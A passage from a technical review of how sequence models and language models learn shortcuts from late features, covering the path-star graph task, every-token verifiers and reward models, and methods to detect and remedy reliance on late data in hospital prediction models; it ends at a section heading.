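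They trained GPT-2 Large, a smaller transformer, and Mamba (a recurrent architecture) on 200,000 graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, all three chose the correct path about as often as random guessing would. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large, and its path lengths include the start node.

| Graph | Standard training | Trained on the first node only | Teacherless training | Reversed path |
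|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 10.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

To confirm that the models used the lookup, the researchers gave them a random neighbour of the start node as the first step. Except on the graphs with 20 paths, the models followed the path through that neighbour to its end in 96% to 100% of cases, whether or not it led to the goal.

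Teacherless training replaces the correct preceding nodes with meaningless placeholders, so the model has to predict the whole path from the prompt. This removed the lookup and let GPT-2 Large solve three of the five graphs in the table. The smaller transformer solved only the simplest graph, and Mamba solved none. In the reversed version, the model writes the path from the goal to the start, so it can find each node from the previous one with a single lookup.

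Training on the first node alone also failed. The lookup therefore seems to remove the help that the later nodes would have given, rather than corrupt what the model learns about the first node.

### How this differs from final-only training

The correct preceding nodes make the training examples too easy, as the comfort-care note does in a patient's record. Averaging accuracy over tokens can also hide the failure. On a graph with five paths of five nodes, a model that guesses the first node after the start and looks up the other three gets 80% of these four nodes right on average under teacher forcing, but only 20% of complete paths.

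However, teacher forcing already trains on every prefix. The loss includes the first node, and the input for predicting it is the prompt and the start node in both training and use. Adding shorter prefixes would help a hospital model trained only on complete records but would change nothing here.

The prompt also contains everything needed to find the first node, whereas a patient's measurements at hour 6 may leave the outcome uncertain. The path-star models fail even on new graphs generated in the same way as the training graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore distinguish the cheat they describe from ordinary shortcuts based on the question, which usually fail only when the data change. The student model that copied an answer from an earlier row of the same question is a closer parallel, because it also made a prediction at every step with part of the answer in its input.

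This failure also differs from the buildup of small errors as a model writes, because the model goes wrong at the first node. When the researchers supplied the correct first node, accuracy barely fell even on paths of 40 nodes.

### Is teacher forcing the whole cause?

Frydenlund reproduced the failure in 2024, including the result for the first node alone, and then changed how the prompt presented the graph. With ordinary teacher forcing, a small transformer learned the task in all 11 runs at every size from two to five paths when the prompt kept each path's edges together and in order and put the goal before the graph. This format has its own shortcut because the first node always appears in the graph a fixed number of positions before the goal. With shuffled edges, the same kind of model still failed in every run.

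In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) found several ways to make the shuffled version learnable while keeping teacher forcing. One disrupts the lookup by replacing some of the correct preceding nodes with blanks or random nodes. Two others leave the lookup available. The first trains on paths of different lengths, and the second names a random node on the path as the goal instead of always the last one.

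Frydenlund's explanation is that these changes provide easier versions of the same problem. If the goal is two steps from the start, the model only has to trace one edge back to find the first node, and it can build on that method for longer paths. In the original task, whenever the model has to trace a path, it has to trace the full length.

One of the failed experiments supports this view. Models had to start by listing the first and last node of every path in pairs, a step that requires no choice between paths. They learned to identify both groups of nodes but usually could not pair them correctly, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty lies in reconstructing a path, not in planning.

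All of the methods stopped working as the graphs grew. With Bachmann and Nagarajan's original settings, naming a random goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs.

The amount of training data also matters. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) generated new graphs throughout training, up to a limit of 50 million. Left-to-right transformers did learn the task, but the number of examples they needed rose steeply with the size of the graph. Diffusion models, which can fill in tokens in any order, needed far fewer examples and filled in the path from the goal to the start. When both kinds of model had to predict only the first node, they needed similar amounts of data. Unlike Bachmann and Nagarajan, who trained only on the answer, Trainin and colleagues also trained their models to predict the text of the graph itself,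 which they found critical for the left-to-right models.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how long a path models can handle when the first node is the only training target. A small transformer learned to handle paths with up to three nodes after the start. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with examples in the prompt but no fine-tuning. The failure of Bachmann and Nagarajan's small transformer fits the three-node limit, because their shortest paths have four nodes after the start.

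Models fine-tuned on five-node paths could solve some problems with up to eight nodes, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight nodes never did better than guessing. A model trained to write out the backward steps solved 20-node paths after only 20 training updates. The models could therefore carry out longer searches than they could learn to do from the final answer alone.

These results narrow the original claim. Teacher forcing does not always prevent a model from learning the task, and blocking the lookup is not always necessary. The failure also depends on the lack of easier examples, how the prompt presents the graph and the amount of data. But teacher forcing contributes by making the later nodes too easy to predict for the model to learn the backward search from them, and I think Frydenlund's account is compatible with that part of Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument.

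### Remedies tested in 2025 and 2026

Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, changed only the training text. They inserted copies of some later nodes before the first node, between special markers, so that the model had to predict them before it could use the lookup. For graphs with 2, 5 and 20 five-node paths, accuracy rose from 50%, 20% and 5% respectively to 100%. With two ten-node paths, accuracy stayed near 50% when the model wrote the path directly, but reached 91% when it first wrote some intermediate nodes itself.

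Another remedy is to train the model to predict several future tokens at once. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two paths of five nodes and 500,000 training examples. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%, although it still wrote one token at a time when generating text. The extra target is the node after the first, which takes one fewer step to trace back from the goal, so predicting it is an easier version of the problem in Frydenlund's sense.

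Huang and colleagues also tested binary trees, where every node on the path branches and the lookup no longer gives the answer. Accuracy with ordinary training improved with more data and larger models, but training to predict several tokens at once was still more accurate in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic problem that requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% with seven predicted tokens. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

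These methods have drawbacks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several methods with extra token predictions made models significantly worse at predicting the next token. Diffusion models can be unreliable to train. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), most variants reached nearly 100% on graphs with five paths, but some training runs made no progress.

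It is less clear how much the failure matters for ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on stories would learn to write a resolution from the events before it, without learning to plan those events around the resolution. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends the argument to simple open-ended tasks, such as generating two siblings followed by their parent. Frydenlund doubts that the problem will be as severe in complex tasks, since small changes to the graph task made it learnable.

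### Verifiers trained at the end or at every token

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) provides an early comparison closer to the hospital case. A GPT-3 model wrote 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school maths problems, and the researchers labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict this label. For each test problem, the verifier then chose the solution it rated most likely to be correct from 100 new ones.

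One version of the verifier predicted only after the last token, and another predicted after every token. The every-token version learned more slowly at first but ended up choosing better solutions. It was still improving late in training, while the other version soon began to overfit.

Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting correctness throughout a solution encourages a verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the correct answer. A verifier that has memorised the answers to the training problems can label every finished training solution by checking its final answer, which is a late feature, without using the reasoning, but this doesn't help with a new problem.

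The verifier that predicts only at the end of a solution is trained only on final observations. Those training inputs are suitable for choosing among finished solutions, but not for scoring unfinished ones, as developers do when they use the scores to abandon a bad attempt or reward individual steps. Cobbe and colleagues tested only finished solutions, so their result shows that training on prefixes can also improve predictions on complete sequences.

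### One label for every token

A verifier that makes a prediction after every token needs a label for every token. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes the usual method, which copies the solution's final label to every token. A mistaken step is therefore labeled "correct" if the solution ends correctly, and correct early steps are labeled "incorrect" if the solution later goes wrong.

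Whether these labels are suitable depends on what the score should mean. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a partial solution as

q_t = P(final answer is correct | x, s_≤t)

where x is the problem and s_≤t is the first t steps. Suppose that 50 attempts begin with the same sound set-up and 40 of them end correctly. The set-up then gets the label 1 forty times and the label 0 ten times. The prediction with the lowest cross-entropy loss is 0.8, which is the correct probability of success from that point. The copied labels are noisy, but their average is right.

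The variance of a single label is q_t(1 − q_t), which is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely and close to zero near the end, when the outcome is almost settled. Early labels are therefore usually the noisiest. Averaging over 50 attempts removes most of the noise, but with only five attempts from the sound set-up, there would be a 6% chance that most of them failed. Longer partial solutions are rarely identical, so a model often has just one label for each and must generalise from similar cases. This helps explain why Cobbe and colleagues' every-token verifier learned slowly at first.

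Copied labels are useful when developers want to know whether an attempt is likely to succeed and have enough varied attempts to average out the noise. They are less useful for finding the step with a mistake, since a model may make a mistake and then correct it. The probability of success also depends on which model writes the rest of the solution. A set-up that leads a weak model to the right answer 80% of the time might nearly always work for a stronger one, so developers need new labels when the model changes.

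*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) objects that one shared label ignores how much each part of a solution contributed to the result. It instead requires consistency across the whole sequence, which lets scores vary between prefixes. But a shared label does not force a well-trained model to give every prefix the same score, as the example of the set-up shows. The objection is stronger when there are few attempts to learn from.

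Developers can also reduce the noise by having a model finish the same partial solution several times, which a hospital can't do with a patient. *Better Process Supervision* uses eight continuations per step for one of its comparison models. If the true probability is 0.8, eight continuations reduce the standard error of the label from 0.40 to 0.14, but a ten-step solution then requires 80 continuations.

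*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) describes a less resource-intensive way to inform the scoring model, which is to show it other attempts at the same problem and their outcomes. The average outcome gives the probability of success at the start. The correct answer alone would be enough to judge a finished solution, but it doesn't indicate how often the model that writes the solutions makes mistakes before reaching an answer.

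### End-trained scorers on unfinished solutions

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, measured what happens when developers train a scorer on finished solutions and use it on parts of them. They studied implicit reward models, which score a solution by comparing a trained language model with a reference model, usually the version from before this training:

score = β × Σ_t log( π_trained(y_t | s_t) / π_reference(y_t | s_t) )

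Here y_t is a token, s_t is everything before it, and β is a scaling constant. A token raises the score if the trained model assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does.

Standard training compares only the sum of the token scores with the final label, but developers then use part of that sum to score an unfinished solution or a single step. A total of 3 over 100 tokens could come from 0.03 at each token or from 3 at the last token and 0 at the others. The training loss is the same, but the score halfway through is 1.5 in the first case and 0 in the second. Final-only training causes the same underspecification in hospital models.

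Gao and colleagues instead divide the running sum by the number of tokens so far and train this average to predict the final label at every token. The table compares the two methods on ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can locate mistakes in a solution, and on choosing the best of 4, 16 or 64 finished solutions. The ProcessBench results are F1 scores, and the others are the percentage of chosen solutions that were correct.

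| Base model | Locating mistakes: end-trained | Locating mistakes: every token | Choosing solutions: end-trained | Choosing solutions: every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

Training at every token improved models' ability to locate mistakes by 3 to 14 points but made little difference to how well they chose among finished solutions, except with the smallest Qwen model. The clinical-notes experiment had a similar pattern, with a large gap on early notes and almost none on complete records.

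The use of prefixes may not fully explain the gap on ProcessBench. Its solutions are formatted differently from those in training, and Gao and colleagues suspect that the end-trained scorers had overfitted to the training format. The new method also changed the scaling of the scores and added a margin between successful and failed solutions. ProcessBench also tests whether individual steps are correct, while the training labels record only whether the whole attempt succeeded.

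Scoring partial solutions poorly can affect later training. Gao and colleagues used the scorers as an extra source of reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 14.5% on five maths benchmarks with neither scorer, 13.3% with the end-trained scorer and 16.3% with the every-token scorer. The end-trained scorer did not lower the average for Llama 3.2-1B, which scored 4.2%, 4.5% and 4.7% in the same three conditions.

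The best token weighting depended on how the scorer would be used. Giving early tokens more weight when training Qwen3-0.6B raised the ProcessBench score from 39.1 to 40.1 but lowered accuracy in choosing finished solutions on one benchmark from 45.2% to 43.1%. Giving late tokens more weight lowered the ProcessBench score to 37.2 and raised the accuracy to 46.5%. Llama 3.2-1B showed the same trade-off. A developer should therefore decide when the scorer will make its predictions before choosing how to weight the training examples.

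The term "outcome reward model" covers scorers trained in different ways. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an outcome reward model as one that predicts the final result at every token. *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark for language models that use software tools, trains its outcome model only on a special token at the end of each run, and its process models on labels placed after individual steps. If a developer put the end token halfway through an agent's run to decide whether to stop the run, the outcome model would have to score a kind of input it never received in training.

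## How to detect reliance on late features

A developer who has only complete records can still test a model on unfinished ones by cutting the complete records short. The tests below do this in different ways. Each can mislead, mainly because a sound model and a failing one may both rely heavily on the last step of a complete record.

### Scoring the model at every prefix

The most direct test is to cut the test records at several times, such as 6, 20 and 50 hours after admission, and score the model at each. The developer keeps only the patients still under observation at that time, gives the model what their records contained by then, and has it predict what it will need to predict in use, such as whether the patient will die within 24 hours. Chen suggests cutting by elapsed time instead of the number of steps if measurements are very irregular, because a patient's tenth set of measurements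 might come after two hours in intensive care or after ten days on an ordinary ward.

AUROC alone is not enough to detect reliance on late features. It did not reveal the failure in Case A of the ten-step example, but comparing the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the event would have.

The warning sign is performance close to chance for most of the stay, followed by a sharp rise at the end, but a good model produces the same curve if the early data contain little information. Lê and colleagues trained a separate model for each weekly cutoff from day 7 to day 56 of Open University courses and found a marked improvement around week three. Each model's training and test records were cut at the same day, so a mismatch between training and use cannot explain the improvement.

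The developer should compare the model with a reference model trained on records cut off at the step being tested. In Case A, the final-only model was right 50% of the time at step three, while a model trained on step three would have been right 80% of the time. The 30-point gap is the evidence of failure. If both models had scored 50%, there would have been nothing to learn at that step.

The reference model can also be poor. *A comparison of regression models for static and dynamic prediction* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2024) compared models that predict bloodstream infections in patients with a central venous catheter, a tube placed in a large vein. The models updated the seven-day risk every day for up to 30 days. The data began with 30,862 catheter episodes, but only 872 lasted beyond day 30. From day 10 onwards, separate models for each day had lower AUROCs than the other models and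 showed signs of overfitting, whereas most models trained on all the days together did better. A final-only model that matches a weak reference on day 20 may still be poor, so the developer should also report how many patients and events remain at each time.

The catheter study also shows that performance does not always rise towards the end. AUROC peaked at 0.747 on day 5 and fell sharply after day 16. In *Comparison of static and dynamic random forests models for EHR data* (2024), which predicts the same kind of infection, a random forest had an AUROC of 0.752 on the first day and 0.764 two days later. Unlike a model that depends on a late feature, it reached most of its performance at the start.

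Part of any change along the curve comes from patients leaving. *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring* (2017), a benchmark of models that predict how business processes such as insurance claims will end, adds a curve for long cases only. In a hospital, a curve for patients who stayed at least 50 hours would cover the same people at hours 6, 20 and 50. Staff cannot know at hour 6 who will stay that long, so this curve helps diagnose a model but does not estimate its performance on the ward.

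Developers who need a single figure can use the average in *Two-step interpretable modeling of Intensive Care Acquired Infections* (2023), which weights the AUROC at each prediction time t_k by R(t_k), the number of patients still at risk:

AUROC_global = Σ_k R(t_k) × AUROC(t_k) / Σ_k R(t_k)

Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.60 on day 1, with 1,000 patients, and 0.95 on day 10, with 50 patients. The simple average is 0.78, but the average weighted by number of patients is 0.62, which is closer to the performance the hospital would see.

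A curve by lead time instead plots performance at set times before the event, for example 24, 12, 6 and 1 hours before death. It shows how much warning staff can expect. But this test is outcome-aligned, so the result can depend heavily on the comparison time chosen for patients who never have the event.

### Removing or shuffling steps

Another test, called ablation, damages part of each complete record. The developer scores the model on the intact records, then scores it again after randomly swapping the last steps among patients. The developer then restores the last steps, swaps the earlier histories instead, and scores the model a third time. With Chen's magical feature, swapping the last steps would lower the AUROC from 1 to 0.5, while swapping the histories would leave it at 1.

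This pattern proves that the model relies on the last step, but not that it will fail at hour 6. In Case B of the ten-step example, a fully trained model's accuracy would also drop to chance if the developer shuffled the flag, and would not change if they shuffled the early signal. Yet that model was right 80% of the time at steps one to nine.

A more informative version deletes the last step and compares the original model with a new one trained without that step. If the original model's AUROC falls to 0.55 and the new one reaches 0.80, the earlier steps contained useful information that the original had not learned to use. If both score 0.55, the earlier steps did not contain that information.

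The way the developer removes a step also affects the result. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) warn in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* that removing inputs makes the test data unlike the training data, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone. They avoided the problem by using synthetic data, which let them replace each removed value with a new draw from the known distribution. A hospital cannot do this because it doesn't know the true distribution of its data. Swapping last steps between patients keeps the individual values realistic, but it can create unrealistic records, such as a healthy patient's record that ends with a comfort-care note.

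For late features, some of this difference is what the developer wants to measure, since the hospital will use the model on records without the last step. The shortened record should therefore look exactly as it did at the previous step. Filling the last step with zeros or averages creates a record that would never occur on the ward.

Ablation can also miss a late feature that appears in more than one place. Suppose a record contains a comfort-care note from hour 60 and an order to stop blood tests from hour 70. Deleting either one may barely affect the prediction because the other provides the same information. Removing the last hour, then the last six hours, then the last 24 would reveal both. The study of intensive-care infections plots the change in AUROC from removing each predictor in turn as a heat map by prediction time, which would help identify the input responsible.

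The reverse test adds the late feature to records that lack it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used such a test on image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added the suspected shortcut for a class, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, to images that a model had not assigned to that class, and measured how often the model switched to that class. They counted a model as reliant on the shortcut if it switched in more than 85% of cases, and as normal if it switched in fewer than 10%.

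A developer could likewise add a comfort-care note to the records of patients who the model predicts, at hour 6, will survive. The result needs more careful interpretation than with a hospital tag, because a comfort-care note is a real sign of danger. A high score shows how strongly the model responds to the note, but not whether it can predict without one.

### Training a baseline on the last observation

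A developer can also check whether the last step alone is enough to predict the outcome. Language researchers call this kind of test a partial-input baseline. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure: choose which part of the input to keep, reduce all training and test examples to that part, train a model from scratch, and test it on the reduced examples. If a model trained on the last observation does about as well as one trained on the whole sequence, final-only training does little to make a network learn from the history.

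A baseline that uses only the last observation can perform well for harmless reasons. *How much of the past matters?* (2022) followed potassium levels in patients with heart failure. Models that used only the last measured value had a concordance index of 0.69, while one that summarised the whole potassium curve reached 0.745. (The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order, so 0.5 is chance.) The last value provided most of the predictive power because it is a good indicator of the patient's current state. Repeating the baseline at earlier times helps to distinguish this case from reliance on a late feature. If the measurements from hour 6 alone predict almost as well as those from hour 71, the baseline's performance does not depend on anything specific to the final step.

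#### Why a weak baseline does not prove the data clean

Feng and colleagues demonstrated the problem with natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They added one code word to each sentence. When the premise contained code word A, the answer was "supports" if the hypothesis contained B, "contradicts" if it contained F, and "neither" if it contained D. Each code word on its own was equally common with all three answers. A baseline trained on only one of the sentences could therefore do no better than chance using the code words, while a model given both sentences could use them to get every answer right.

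A last-observation baseline can miss a shortcut that depends on a change between steps. Suppose a hospital moves dying patients to a different room, but every room also holds patients who recover. The room number at the last step doesn't predict who will die, so the baseline does badly. A model trained on the whole sequence can still use the recent room change as a shortcut. Developers should therefore also train baselines on the last two steps, and others on the length of the record alone.

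Feng and colleagues found a milder example in real data. A BERT classifier was right 88.3% of the time when given both the premise and the hypothesis, and 70.1% when given only the hypothesis. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the hypothesis-only accuracy to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the examples it had got wrong without that word. The word would rarely help a person. In one example, the model used "camera" to decide that a boy was not crying.

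#### Why a strong baseline does not prove the model ignores the rest

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, examined the opposite mistake. On the same task, their hypothesis-only model was right 70% of the time, and a model with both sentences was right 91%. To test whether the full model used the premise, they took examples that a simpler model could already solve and rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. They made 600 such examples from this task and a related one.

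The full model was right on 75% to 90% of the rewritten examples in every group except those whose answer had changed from "neither" to "supports". On those it was right only 42% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. So the model did use the premise, though less reliably for that change.

This result is only partly reassuring for hospital models. Predicting from the hypothesis alone gave the wrong answer in 30% of cases, so the full model could reduce its errors by learning from the premise. Chen's magical feature leaves no such errors to reduce. A developer can still use the method by keeping a patient's last step and replacing the earlier history, but only where the history could change the correct answer. For example, if the last step records the patient's death, changing an earlier pulse reading would not change the correct answer.

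### Attributing predictions to time steps

Attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Ibarra and colleagues, who added artificial spikes to time series, built a detector for shortcuts at a single time point. It uses the gradient of the loss, which measures how much the loss would change if one input value changed slightly. For each class c and time point t, the detector averages the gradients over the n_c training series of that class and takes the absolute value:

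δ(t, c) = | (1/n_c) × Σ_i ∂L/∂x_(i,t) |

The score for the class is the share of the total that comes from the largest time point:

score(c) = max_t δ(t, c) / Σ_t δ(t, c)

A score above 0.15 counts as a sign of a shortcut. On GunPoint, the dataset of hand movements, the score for the positive class rose from 0.036 to 0.218 after the researchers added the spike. Across the 24 datasets that the spike clearly affected, the detector flagged the right class in 19 and wrongly flagged the negative class in four. It flagged none of the 24 original versions. The method needs only the trained model and its training data.

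The threshold would not work for very short hospital records. The highest score on an original dataset was 0.146, just below the threshold, and it came from the dataset with the shortest series, at 24 points. The score is the largest of T shares, so it is always at least 1/T. With six or fewer steps, that minimum is at least 0.167, which is above the threshold, so the detector would flag every model trained on records as short as that of the patient with appendicitis. Hospital records also differ in length, so a feature that always appears at the end would fall at a different position in each. Aligning the records by their last step before averaging would solve this.

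Hospital records also contain many inputs at each time step, which makes attribution harder. Ismail and colleagues tested common attribution methods on recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks, using synthetic series in which they knew where the signal was. The methods often found the right time step but marked nearly every input in that step as important. In the hospital case, such a method could identify hour 71 without showing whether the model had used the comfort-care note or the blood pressure. The researchers got much better results by first measuring the importance of each time step, and then the importance of individual inputs within the steps that mattered.

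#### Explanations for survival models

*DynSurvX* explains survival predictions with a similar two-stage method. It uses Shapley values, which measure how much an input changes the prediction on average when it is added to each possible combination of the other inputs. It first ranks each patient's inputs by importance over the whole history. For the important inputs, it then divides the history into shorter and shorter intervals to find when they mattered. This took 41% to 80% less computation than WindowSHAP, an earlier method that examines every input in every interval.

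In a simulation with known importance values, how closely the method's explanations matched those values depended on the model being explained, and the paper gives no single accuracy figure. The match was closest for CoxSig, which also predicted best in that simulation. The explanations for Dynamic-DeepHit put more emphasis on recent observations, both in the simulation and on two clinical datasets.

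This is some evidence, but not proof, that Dynamic-DeepHit is biased toward recent measurements, as its architecture suggests. The paper notes that when a model predicts poorly, any disagreement with the known values could come from the model, the explanation method or both, and Dynamic-DeepHit predicted less well than CoxSig in the simulation. In the clinical data, giving recent measurements more weight may have been justified.

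The paper acknowledges that the first stage can also discard an input that matters only briefly. The comfort-care field is blank for everyone at hour 6, so it would probably rank low there. A developer looking for late features should run the method at the last steps as well as the early ones.

#### Can attribution find a shortcut nobody suspects?

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use, using different kinds of explanation. None of the explanations helped people who had not been told about possible shortcuts. Among those who had been told, only a method that tests for a concept named in advance helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. In separate tests on X-rays and dog pictures, attribution methods also wrongly indicated that sound models relied on shortcuts.

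Attribution can miss a shortcut that is absent from the input, because a faulty model may then produce much the same explanation as a sound one. For example, an explanation at hour 6 cannot highlight a note written later. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes another way to evaluate explanations and concludes that some may detect unknown shortcuts. Attribution seems most useful for following up a specific suspicion, such as the reversed association between blood oxygen and sepsis in the model of Lauritsen and colleagues.

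### Checking when each input entered the record

Some problems are easier to find in the data than in the model. For each prediction, software by Lê and colleagues logs the latest timestamp of any record that contributed to a group of inputs, and stops the run if that timestamp is later than the prediction time. It also removes records dated after the prediction time from every source table before joining tables or computing totals.

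This check is only as reliable as the timestamps, which often record when an event happened rather than when staff entered it. Lê and colleagues exclude inputs whose availability is uncertain unless they state an assumption about it. A model that predicts at every step also needs a check that later inputs do not change its earlier outputs.

Late features pass the timestamp check, but developers can use the same timestamps to find them. They can measure how long before the end of the sequence, or before the event, each input usually first appears. Inputs that rarely appear before the final hours are good candidates for ablation.

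*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes an R software package that compares each input with the outcome and flags any that score 0.90 or more as suspiciously strong. This scan is not yet available for survival models. The package also shuffles the outcomes to test whether a model does better than chance. Korkmaz warns that this test cannot distinguish real signal from leakage, since both produce better-than-chance results.

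Such a scan, run on complete records, would flag both Chen's magical feature and a leaked column that contains the outcome. Running it separately at each prediction time would distinguish them. The magical feature would be uninformative at hour 6 and perfectly predictive at hour 71, while a leaked billing code with no timestamp, attached to every prefix, would look equally predictive at every hour.

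### One sepsis model, three ways of scoring

A model's evaluation results can depend on which predictions the developer counts, even when the model and the patients stay the same. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) applied a convolutional network trained on MIMIC-IV to 40,132 intensive-care admissions in Berlin, of which 4,134 involved sepsis. The network predicted every hour whether sepsis would begin within the next six hours, so it had trained on many prefixes of each stay.

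The researchers compared three methods:

- Continuous scoring counts every hourly prediction before the onset of sepsis. A prediction is a positive case if sepsis begins within six hours.
- Fixed-horizon scoring counts one prediction per patient, made six hours before onset.
- Peak scoring counts only the highest score each patient reached before onset.

Patients without sepsis have no onset time, so their records ran to discharge or to the end of the seventh day. In a second version, called onset matching, the researchers paired each of these patients with a sepsis patient and ended both records the same number of hours after admission.

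| Scoring method | Berlin AUROC, no matching | Effect of matching, Berlin | Effect of matching, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.67 | Minimal | −0.06 |
| Fixed horizon | 0.61 | Minimal | −0.14 |
| Peak | Similar to continuous | +0.08 | +0.04 |

Under continuous scoring without matching, the network had an AUROC of 0.84 on its original American test set and 0.67 in Berlin. The scoring method was the same, so the drop reflects differences between the datasets. They may differ in patients, treatment and record-keeping, and also in how sepsis was defined, since the Berlin data had no microbiological culture results.

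#### When the aligned test gives the lower figure

Fixed-horizon scoring is outcome-aligned, and in earlier experiments outcome-aligned tests tended to overstate a model's performance. On the Berlin data, however, it gave a lower figure than continuous scoring (0.61 against 0.67). On the American data it gave a slightly higher figure than continuous scoring, but that figure fell by 0.14 when the researchers matched the onsets.

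Do and colleagues attribute that loss to the effect Sherman and colleagues described, since without matching the comparison patients were close to discharge and easy to recognise as low-risk. Matching moved the comparison to an earlier time, when prediction was harder.

An opposite effect may explain why fixed-horizon scoring gave the lower figure in Berlin. All of its positive cases come from exactly six hours before onset, while those in continuous scoring come from one to six hours before, and the network generally did better closer to onset. This is an inference, but it fits the results after matching, when fixed-horizon scoring gave the lower figure on both datasets. An aligned test can therefore give a figure that is too high or too low, depending on how hard its positive and negative cases are.

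The scoring method also changed which model looked best. Logistic regression beat the convolutional network under fixed-horizon scoring in Berlin without matching, but the convolutional network did better in every other main comparison.

#### Peak scores and length of stay

Peak scoring imitates a system that raises one alarm per patient as soon as the score crosses a threshold. Its weakness is that longer records have more chances to reach a high score. If a healthy patient has an independent 1% chance each hour of scoring above the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% over 10 hours (1 − 0.99^10) and about 63% over 100 hours.

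Peak scoring makes the model look worse than it is if patients without sepsis have longer records than patients with sepsis, whose records stop at onset. Matching the record lengths raised the AUROC by 0.08 in Berlin. The same effect may have lowered the first Epic model's results at Michigan.

#### Which figure should a hospital use?

Do and colleagues prefer continuous scoring without matching because it reflects how a hospital would use the model, hour after hour until discharge. They also counted alarms at a threshold that detected 80% of sepsis onsets. In Berlin, the network would have raised 0.74 alarms per hour for patients with sepsis and 0.55 for those without. On the American data, the rates were 0.70 and 0.25. Silencing repeat alarms for four hours reduced the Berlin rates to 0.18 and 0.14, so patients without sepsis would still have set off alarms almost as often as patients with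 it.

The researchers also extended the prediction window to up to 100 hours before onset, when they would not expect a model to detect sepsis specifically. Performance fell towards chance on the Berlin data but stayed higher on the American data. They suggest that the network may have learned general signs of poor health or patterns specific to the American hospital. Good scores on early prefixes therefore don't always show that a model has learned early signs of the condition itself.

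Continuous scoring is the best overall measure for a model that runs every hour, but it averages over the whole stay. A model that fails for the first six hours can still have a good average if most of its predictions come later, so a hospital also needs the results broken down by time since admission.

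## Training on every prefix of a sequence

Prefix training cuts each record at earlier steps and uses each shortened record as a training example with its own label. Chen recommends it as the remedy for the magical feature and writes that it "could be essential in practice". In an example cut at hour 6, the late field is blank, as it would be on the ward at that hour, so the model can reduce its loss only by learning from the pulse, the blood pressure and the pain, although it can still use the field in an example cut at hour 71.

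### One record, several examples

Chen's procedure for a sequence with M steps is:

1. For each step m from 1 to M, copy the first m steps and leave out the rest.
2. Set the time to the event to Y + (V^(M) − V^(m)), where Y is the time from the last step to the event.
3. Keep the type of event, or the mark that shows the record is censored.
4. Train on all M examples, the last of which is the original sequence.

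Suppose a patient visits a clinic at months 0, 6 and 10 and has the event three months after the last visit.

| Visits the model receives | Calculation | Time to event | Event within 6 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 3 + (10 − 0) | 13 months | No |
| Months 0 and 6 | 3 + (10 − 6) | 7 months | No |
| Months 0, 6 and 10 | 3 + (10 − 10) | 3 months | Yes |

All three labels correspond to an event at month 13. If the patient had instead left the study at month 13 without the event, the same calculations would give minimum times to the event.

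When an event can happen more than once during a stay, *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (Yèche, Burger and colleagues, 2024) divides the stay into episodes that each end at the next event. Each label gives the time to the next event, while the inputs still go back to admission. The model makes no predictions while an event is in progress.

Chen also suggests a version that needs less computation, which draws one random prefix from each sequence in every epoch (a pass through the training data). Over 30 epochs, the model would train on each of the clinic patient's three prefixes about ten times.

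### Choosing where to cut

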